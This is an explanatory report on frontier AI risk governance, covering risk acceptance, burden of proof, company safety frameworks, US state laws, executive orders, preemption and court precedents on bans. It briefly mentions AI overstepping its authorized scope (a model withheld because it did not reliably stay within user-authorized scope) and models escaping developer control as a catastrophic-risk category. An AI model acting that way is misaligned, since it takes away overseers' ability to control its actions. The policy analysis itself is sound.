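# Who may declare frontier AI risks unacceptable, and what evidence bans, moratoria and licenses require

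## What is decided when a risk is called unacceptable?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws often identify such models by the amount of computing power used to train them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists dangers from these systems that include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of human control. A government can respond by forbidding a model, putting it on hold, requiring its developer to obtain permission first, or ordering a running system to stop. Each of these steps rests on someone's judgment that a risk is unacceptable. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, already bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people. However, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes that the Act does not directly address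 the risk of human extinction.

Calling a risk unacceptable involves both risk assessment and risk acceptance. Risk assessment is the factual estimate of what harm could occur, how likely it is and how uncertain the estimate is. Risk acceptance is the value judgment about whether a society may bear the risk.

Suppose two people study the same model and agree that its release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people. The first calculates an expected loss of ten lives, weighs that against the medical research the model would speed up, and votes for release. The second thinks that no company may expose 10,000 people to such a risk without their consent, whatever the benefit. They agree on the facts, so if another year of testing moved the estimate to 1 in 800 or 1 in 1,300, neither would have a reason to change sides. Someone else might accept these odds once but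 reject them as a general policy, because a hundred independent releases at 1 in 1,000 would carry a nearly 10 percent chance of at least one disaster.

People can also agree on how much risk is acceptable but disagree about how large the risk is. Two people who both reject any risk above 1 in 10,000 may argue over whether the true figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and evidence could settle that dispute. A rough way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart is to ask whether a better measurement would end the disagreement.

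AI companies have mostly avoided stating how much risk is too much. In 2024 *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* observed that companies defined "too risky to release" by what a model can do, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes such capability thresholds as the best practice among them. A developer checks a capability threshold with a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, including harmful tasks. This test does not establish how likely a disaster is or how much likelihood people should accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for ruling out "severe harm" without defining it, and asks for a maximum tolerable risk, ideally in terms of probability and severity. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no widely agreed criteria for when a risk passes from acceptable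 to intolerable. Adding risks together is even harder, because cyberattacks, physical injury and the erosion of public trust have no common unit, and creating one requires a value judgment.

### Where the separation comes from, and what is wrong with it

Chemical regulators faced this problem decades earlier. By the early 1980s, critics were attacking US federal decisions on saccharin, nitrites, formaldehyde and asbestos, and some wanted to take the science away from the regulatory agencies. Congress asked for a study, and the National Research Council produced *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which became known as the Red Book.

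The National Research Council divides regulatory action into risk assessment and risk management. Assessment has up to four steps. The assessor asks whether a substance causes a given harm (hazard identification), how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the substance people encounter, then estimates how many people would be harmed, stating the uncertainties. Risk management compares possible responses and selects one, using the assessment along with political, social, economic and engineering information. The Council says this selection necessarily involves value judgments on "the acceptability of risk" and on whether the costs of control are reasonable.

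The committee wanted agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two activities, but it did not want separate organisations to carry them out. It reasoned that moving the assessors elsewhere would add nothing to the available knowledge and would make assessments less responsive to what regulators needed and when they needed it. The US Environmental Protection Agency later wrote that it had built the report's principles into its practice.

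The main difficulty with the separation is that values enter the estimate before anyone judges whether the risk is acceptable. The National Academies' Red Book itself acknowledges this. Its first chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, gives three mathematical models' estimates of the dose of diethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen, that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninetyfold spread. Experiments cannot easily show which model is right, because the models fit the effects observable at high doses about equally well and diverge at the low doses that regulators care about. Some models can be ruled out as biologically implausible, but several remain. An assessor who then picks the most cautious one has made a policy decision within the scientific assessment. The committee called such decisions "risk assessment policy" and recommended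 that agencies write guidelines for them in advance and state the basis of each choice.

These choices reflect a preference between two errors, restricting something harmless and permitting something harmful. With limited data, a method that makes fewer errors of the first kind will usually make more of the second. A standard statistical test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect, and rejects it only on strong evidence, so an inconclusive result leaves the activity looking safe. *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, a chapter in a 1996 National Academies successor to the Red Book, describes this as an implicit bias that puts more of the burden on those who would restrict a hazard. The same chapter asks whether a 30 percent lifetime cancer risk to one person is better or worse than a 15 percent risk to each of two people. The expected number of cancers is the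 same in both cases, and further analysis cannot determine which is preferable.

Other questions do not fit the neat division because they are about facts and can be put in scientific language, but science cannot answer them. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called these questions "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). One of his examples concerns low doses of radiation. Standard-setters had accepted a yearly dose of about 170 millirems for groups of the public. If the effect of radiation is proportional to dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, but confirming that by direct experiment at the 95 percent confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Another example is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers put at something like 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. They calculated this by combining the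 failure rates of components, but had no proof that they had thought of every way a reactor can fail. Measuring the rate directly would require running, say, 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

Weinberg also counted the behaviour of particular individuals and questions of what is valuable as trans-scientific. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that this category confuses inherently unanswerable questions with those that are unanswerable only in the present state of knowledge. Waiting for research makes sense if research can eventually answer the question. Testers can find out whether a model's safeguards withstand a known method of attack, but the probability that an unprecedented system causes an unprecedented catastrophe seems closer to Weinberg's reactor example.

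His own advice was to answer first every question that science can answer, then send the rest to an adversary procedure, where opposing experts are cross-examined before a board. He left the choice between proceeding and stopping to politics. His example was the supersonic airliner. Experts could agree on the link between sunlight and skin cancer, and could argue about how exhaust gases affect the ozone layer, but whether to build the aircraft depended on values that people did not share.

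The separation is still useful for sorting questions, since the two people in the example above agree about one thing and disagree about another. It works less well for dividing the work between experts and politicians, because a panel of experts that reports a single number has usually made some value choices to reach it, and the politician who receives the number may never see those choices.

### Who decides, and with what instrument

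Four kinds of decision-maker share these decisions. A legislature can weigh values openly, and its members answer to voters. It can also settle a good deal of detail: the Congressional Research Service's *Risk Assessment and Regulation in the Federal Government* notes that Congress sometimes mandates which risks agencies address, how far they control them and by what means. Otherwise, it delegates part of the decision to an agency, within limits set by statute. An agency has specialist staff and continuous contact with an industry, but its powers come from the statute and it has to defend its decisions on a record.

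The executive, meaning a president, governor or cabinet, directs agencies, may hold emergency powers and in some systems can block legislation. Druzin and colleagues recount that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's frontier AI safety bill, in September 2024. They also recount that the Trump administration revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which shows that a later executive can undo an earlier one's decisions. Courts act last, and only when someone brings a case. They mainly decide whether the other institutions stayed within the law, and in principle they let those institutions judge whether the risk is acceptable.

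The instruments differ most in how they place the burden of proof, the rule that says which side loses if the evidence is insufficient.

A ban is a prohibition with no set end date. Its supporters must first make the case for it, either by winning a legislative majority or, if an agency issues the ban, by satisfying the terms of the statute. Once the ban is in force, anyone who wants to lift it must make the case for doing so, so uncertainty favors whichever rule is already in place.

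A moratorium is a prohibition that ends on a set date, after a specified event or upon a finding. It begins like a ban, but the way it ends can reverse the burden of proof. If it expires on a fixed date, its supporters must make their case again to keep it, even if nothing more has been learned about the risk. If it lasts until some body finds the technology safe, it stays in force without that finding, and the people who want to proceed must obtain it.

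An applicant must obtain a license before starting an activity and must justify receiving it, so missing evidence counts against the applicant from the start. In the American reactor hearings that Weinberg describes, a board had to find "reasonable assurance" that public health and safety would not suffer before it could allow construction. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licensing the deployment of frontier models, and potentially their development. It also considers a supervisory authority with power to identify and sanction breaches of safety standards. Under such an authority, a developer could normally go ahead, and the authority would have to establish any breach.

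An emergency order is a temporary order by an official that suspends or restricts an activity already under way. The official normally has to show grounds for acting, but the evidence can often be weaker than a permanent measure would require. The order's short duration helps justify this lower standard, because it limits the harm from a mistaken order while someone gathers better evidence.

### Burden of proof, standard of proof, standard of review

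People who say "there is no proof that these models are dangerous" may mean different things. They may mean that the government should have to prove danger, which is a claim about the burden of proof. They may mean that the existing evidence is too weak, which depends on the standard of proof, or how convincing evidence must be for a decision-maker to accept a factual claim. Or they may mean that a court should strike down a rule, which depends on the standard of review, or how closely a court checks a legislature's or agency's decision.

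Suppose a developer applying for a license must show that a model's safeguards work, and the agency judges from the evidence that there is a 60% chance they do. The developer succeeds if the standard of proof is "more likely than not", but fails on the same evidence if the statute requires 90%. (Statutes seldom state a percentage; these figures are illustrative.) If the agency instead had to show with 90% probability that the safeguards do not work, the developer could release the model, because the agency puts that probability at only 40%.

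The burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is higher. Under "more likely than not", the burden decides only cases that are close to a tie. Under a nine-in-ten standard, whoever carries the burden loses whenever the probability of the disputed claim is between one in ten and nine in ten. Weinberg's mouse experiment illustrates how a demanding standard can increase the evidence required. Lowering the confidence level from 95 to 60 percent reduced the number of mice needed from 8 billion to 195 million, about a fortieth. Statistical confidence and legal proof are different scales, so the comparison shows only the direction of the effect, and even the smaller experiment was infeasible. When nobody can run the decisive test, the party with the burden loses unless the standard allows weaker or indirect evidence.

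If an agency refuses a license and the developer sues, judges do not normally repeat the safety evaluation. Under a deferential standard of review, they ask whether a reasonable agency could have reached the same decision on the same record, and they may uphold a refusal they would not have issued themselves. Stricter standards require the agency to justify more of its reasoning, and under the strictest, the court decides the matter afresh. An agency can therefore win in court because it explained its decision well enough, even if it was wrong about the model. A legislature usually does not have to meet a standard of proof to pass a ban, so the outcome of a legal challenge to the ban depends mostly on the standard of review.

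### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has two versions, which affect these rules differently. Under the weak version, scientific uncertainty does not justify withholding protection. Druzin and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that where delay could have irreversible consequences, a lack of full scientific certainty should not postpone preventive measures. They regard the principle as part of general international law, and European Union law makes it binding in some fields. The weak version does not settle who must prove what, how strong a suspicion has to be, or whether the right response is a warning label or a ban.

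In the strong form, the proponent of an activity must show that it is safe. This shifts the burden of proof and makes starting any new activity resemble applying for a license, but it still requires a standard of proof. Weinberg pointed out that no finite experiment can prove any environmental factor totally harmless, so requiring certainty would in effect ban anything new. If the standard were "reasonable assurance" instead, the strong form would work much as the reactor boards did, and the argument would shift to how much assurance is reasonable.

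## Who decides about frontier AI today?

In the United States, the companies that build frontier models mostly decide which risks are acceptable. As of December 2026, no federal statute limits the risk a frontier model may pose, and the main state laws require developers to publish their own limits and keep to them. The White House has added voluntary testing and a voluntary accord, while Congress is debating how much states may require of developers.

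### Companies set the thresholds

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to voluntary commitments (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it chose them. It would then check its models against the thresholds and proceed only if it judged the remaining risk to be below them. If no mitigation could reduce the risk enough, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

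The company controls every step leading to that outcome. It chooses the threshold, arranges the tests and judges whether its safeguards work, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A threshold may refer to a capability, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, so two companies can both comply while measuring different things. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

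At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds of their own, including for AI assistance with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* found that there were still no widely agreed criteria for these cyber threats.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* shows how a company turns test results into a release decision. Staff test a model's capabilities in a few fields, including cyberattacks, and compare the results with two written levels. A model is "High" if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal group reviews the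 safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which decides whether to release the model and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership therefore also decides what counts as a sufficient reduction in risk.

OpenAI applied the highest level for the first time in 2026. In August it said it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It confirmed the finding on September 1 and began releasing the model two days later. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI thus responded to the Critical finding by putting conditions on the release, and it judged for itself that those conditions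 were enough.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters article citing the Wall Street Journal. The reported problem was the model's behavior, which a threshold based only on what a model can do would not necessarily have caught. OpenAI had released one model at its highest danger level and withheld another for unreliable behavior. Both decisions may have been sensible, but outsiders had no published limit on acceptable risk to check them against.

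A company can also change the rule. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 24, 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

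A serious argument for such conditions is that if a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, one company's pause may prevent little harm and may let a less careful developer take the lead. But the conditions also make the acceptable level of risk depend on the competition, so the same model, with the same test results, could be judged too dangerous when its developer is far ahead but acceptable when a rival is close behind. A government could avoid this problem, at least within its own territory, by binding all competitors at once.

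### What the states require

In May 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment but possibly catastrophic, and raised the question of how the legislature should weigh them. SB 53, the law Governor Newsom signed that September, defines the risks and lets developers decide how to weigh them.

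The statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Harm from information already public in a similar form does not count, which introduces the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and classes developers as "large" if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

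These figures only identify the dangers that a developer's framework must address. SB 53 sets no probability of harm above which a developer must hold a model back. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, publish the results of their assessments, report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They must also follow their framework, so any voluntary promise they include in it becomes a legal duty.

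New York's legislature at first went further, passing a Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. This would have set a legal limit, although a vague one, that a court could have enforced whatever a company's own policy said. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition on unreasonably risky releases and brought the Act close to SB 53, requiring developers to publish and follow a framework and to report incidents. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

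Much the same had happened in California, where Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In both states the legislature voted for a limit on risk, but the limit was lost when the bill reached the governor.

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a measure to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a "closely related" statute. Neither description mentions a level of risk that the law would forbid, so SB 315 appears to belong with the laws that make developers disclose and account for their own choices.

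The main objection to this approach is that it leaves unreasonable risks lawful. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant, and still comply. SB 53 would not require a company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market to reduce that risk. The law also provides no systematic way to verify that companies follow their frameworks, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

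This reading of SB 53 seems right, except that if a company's framework commits it to reduce a risk of that kind, the law requires it to do so. But the company can weaken the commitment by publishing a new version of the framework, and Anthropic's February revision shows that developers reconsider their most demanding promises. Liability law may still give victims a claim after a disaster, but it is a weak safeguard against harms large enough to bankrupt the company responsible.

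The main argument for disclosure laws is that legislators knew too little to set good limits. A legislature that considers a danger speculative can't easily justify a numerical limit. If it uses a word like "unreasonable" instead, judges have to decide what the word means, and they may not do so until after people are hurt. Published disclosures at least give legislators and independent experts something to compare and criticize. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but warns that Congress might adopt it as the national rule, which would be much harder to update than a California law.

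### The White House tests but does not license

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

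The steps attached to that label are voluntary for developers. A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies. It may also give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Some officials had compared the plan to a Food and Drug Administration for AI before an earlier draft in May, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* found that both the draft and the final text forbid such a system.

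The NSA therefore decides which models are dangerous enough to warrant the government's attention, but the developer still decides whether to release them. The NSA considers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them, and the public will not get the chance to comment that it normally has when federal agencies set standards. The law firm also thinks voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become more binding over time. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported the order but wanted Congress to make reporting and monitoring mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced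 AI* (2026).

The libertarian Cato Institute contends that the current system is already "a licensing system in disguise", and is worse than an open one because nobody has published what makes a model safe enough and companies have no regular way to appeal. Its main evidence is the government's use of export controls in 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for several weeks. One episode is weak evidence for Cato's further prediction that companies that decline the tests will face retaliation. But the order's wording leaves room for the worry, because its disclaimer about licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. An official who wants to stop a model can look for a power in those laws, even if Congress wrote them for a different purpose.

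The government's next step was also voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) as a promise to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. An external auditor could answer part of the complaint about verification by checking whether a company follows its own rules, but the reported terms do not include a level of risk that those rules must meet.

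### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It affects who decides about frontier AI because the state statutes, despite their gaps, are the main binding American rules written for these models. If Congress displaced them without setting a standard of its own, developers would have fewer legal duties than they have now.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the executive branch's later attempts to limit those laws. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in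 court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The administration also lobbied state legislators. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

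Pressure of this kind can keep a state from passing a law, but it cannot repeal an existing one. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. His argument is strong because preemption requires an act of Congress or a valid agency rule made under one. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission lacks the power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

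The most important proposal in Congress came from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Their June 2026 discussion draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". She meant that the states had set minimum duties that others could add to, while the federal rule would be the most that any state could require.

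In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption clause, which has no end date, would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. A court might read "new" as sparing duties that already exist when the Act passes, but the ban on enforcement and the sponsor's summary both suggest that those duties would be preempted too.

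The clause would override the core requirements of the three state laws, publishing a framework and reporting incidents, because both fall within the listed areas. It would also block any state licensing system that required outside certification or approval before release. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside all three areas. The bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws, rules for those who use or deploy AI systems, protections for minors and rules for a state's own procurement.

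The clause does not clearly cover a state law that forbids the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as the first version of the RAISE Act did, because such a law is not a disclosure rule, an audit or a reporting duty. A developer could still argue that the law conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole. If that argument failed, the bill would displace the mild laws that states have passed but still allow the stricter kind that their governors rejected.

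Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would set a test of acceptable risk. Mitigation would be acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The test gives no weight to the objection about consent and does not specify how to weigh medical advances against a cyberattack.

Under the bill, private verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would do much of the work of applying this test. Each "very large" developer would have to retain one. This category covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards met the benchmark and recommend corrections. Developers would still identify the capability thresholds in their own frameworks, although federal regulations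 would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. The bill would not require a license to release a model.

The November 2026 midterm elections changed the bill's prospects by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal Act but leave more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not published the full text, and the House had not passed the July version. Any bill that Congress leaves unfinished at the end of the year has to start again in January.

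Industry still has a case for a single standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned on December 1 that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent duties would burden small businesses most. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. His point about small businesses is weaker for frontier laws, because their heaviest duties fall on companies with very large revenues.

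At the same event, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, instead proposed leaving catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also objected to a three-year preemption because three years "is a lifetime in AI", although that time limit was in the June draft and not in the bill as introduced. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Trahan's floor would give courts many disputes over whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. A state might, for example, demand faster incident reports but weaker audits.

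## How much evidence does a legislature need to ban a technology?

The FRONTIER Act would let developers keep releasing models under federal supervision. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would instead ban some models outright. In American law, a legislature needs almost no evidence to ban an ordinary product, but it needs much more if the ban burdens a constitutional right such as freedom of speech. A court case over an AI ban would therefore depend largely on whether building or releasing a model counts as speech.

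### Bans on ordinary products

When a law regulates business and affects no fundamental right, American courts apply rational-basis review, their most deferential standard. They uphold the law if a legislator could rationally have believed that it served some legitimate purpose.

The Supreme Court explained how little evidence rational-basis review requires in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). A federal statute required cable television systems to obtain a local franchise, but exempted systems that served only buildings under common ownership. Companies that served separately owned buildings from one satellite dish challenged the distinction as arbitrary. The Court suggested two possible reasons for it, including that systems under common ownership would usually be too small to be worth regulating. The Court did not require Congress to have actually had either reason in mind. It held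 that a legislature's choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and that challengers must disprove every conceivable reason for it.

The same rule protects bans whose factual basis is in dispute. In 1977 Minnesota banned the sale of milk in nonreturnable plastic containers but still allowed paperboard cartons. A state trial court heard the evidence and found that the ban would not achieve its environmental goals. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981) because whether it would help the environment was debatable. The state did not have to convince judges that its legislature was right.

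*Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) extended some of this deference to a law that affected a constitutional right. Congress had banned a method of abortion while the Constitution still protected abortion, and doctors disagreed about whether the method was ever the safest for the patient. The Court upheld the ban, saying legislatures have "wide discretion to pass legislation in areas where there is medical and scientific uncertainty". It repeated the point in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), which upheld Tennessee's ban on certain medical treatments for transgender minors.

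But the judges in *Carhart* did check the facts. They rejected Congress's finding that no medical school taught the procedure and its claim of a medical consensus that the procedure was never necessary. They still upheld the ban because real medical uncertainty remained. So when a right is at stake, a legislature may act while the science is uncertain, but it cannot count on a court to accept a false claim that the science is settled.

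Courts have practical reasons for this deference. Hundreds of legislators may vote for the same ban for different reasons, so, unlike with an agency, there is often no single line of reasoning for a court to review. And if the disagreement is about whether a risk is acceptable, more evidence would not settle it.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

German courts examine legislation more closely than U.S. courts do under rational-basis review. They ask whether a law that restricts property or another basic right is suitable, necessary and proportionate to its aim. Even under that test, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed the legislature to speed up the closure of the country's nuclear plants without new evidence that they were dangerous.

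A 2002 German law gave each nuclear reactor a fixed allowance of electricity that it could still generate before closing. In late 2010 the legislature increased these allowances by enough to keep the reactors running for another 12 years on average. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it withdrew the increase and set a closing date for every reactor, the last at the end of 2022. The government's Reactor Safety Commission had found German plants better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, so the operators could argue that nothing about their own reactors had changed.

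The court ruled on December 6, 2016 that the legislature could treat Fukushima as a reason to speed up the nuclear phase-out, even without new findings of danger. It reasoned that nuclear power carried a small chance of extreme damage and that its use depended heavily on public acceptance, which the legislature was entitled to reassess. In this report's terms, the court let a change in risk acceptance justify the law while the risk assessment stayed much the same.

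The legislature still had to pay for some of the consequences. The court held that closing the plants was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired them. However, the fixed closing dates left two companies, RWE and Vattenfall, unable to use all the electricity allowances they had held since 2002, and the law had to make up for that. It also had to compensate operators for investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 extension before the government changed course in March 2011. The operators got nothing for losing the 2010 allowances, because those came from a political decision and not from their own effort. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four operators about €2.4 billion.

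On this reasoning, a German ban on an AI system would not need a new accident or study, but the state might have to compensate companies it had first encouraged to invest. American law usually provides less compensation. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when Kansas prohibited alcohol. Later cases protect owners better, especially when the government takes physical property, but a developer could not count on compensation for a banned model.

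### When speech is at stake

American courts ask for evidence when a law burdens speech. The amount depends on whether the law singles out speech for its content.

If the law is neutral about content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* concerned a 1992 statute that made cable companies carry local television stations, many of which Congress feared would otherwise fail. In 1994 the Supreme Court said the government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law would materially reduce them. The Court could not tell from the record whether stations were in danger, so it sent the case back for more evidence, which took another 18 months to develop. In 1997 it upheld the law by five votes to four. It asked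 only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether the predictions were right.

Laws that restrict speech because of its content usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the restriction is necessary to serve a compelling interest. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to children with psychological studies linking the games to aggression. The studies showed correlation but not causation, and the effects were small and hard to distinguish from those of cartoons. California asked for the deference that Congress had received in *Turner*. The Court refused, holding that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty" and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

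Minnesota could ban a milk container on disputed evidence, but California could not ban the sale of a video game to a child on arguably better evidence, because the two cases were decided under different standards of review. The standard put the burden of proof on the challenger in the Minnesota case and on the state in the California case.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is probably the closest precedent for a national ban on a digital product. Congress had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. Congress could rely on a reasonable inference, from China's laws and past conduct, that China might use TikTok to collect Americans' data, without proof that it had already done so. A legislature can therefore act before the harm happens,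 even where speech is involved, if it has substantial evidence for the prediction. But it is easier to make such an inference about a foreign government with a record of gathering data than about a kind of machine that nobody has built.

### Is a model speech?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether training or releasing an AI model is protected speech. One argument for protection is that a chatbot produces text that people read, and readers have their own right to receive information. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson defend protection partly on this ground in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). Developers also choose the training data and shape what the model says, much as an editor does. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument for protecting training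 can draw on *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. By analogy, a government could not escape the First Amendment by restricting the computing that produces speech.

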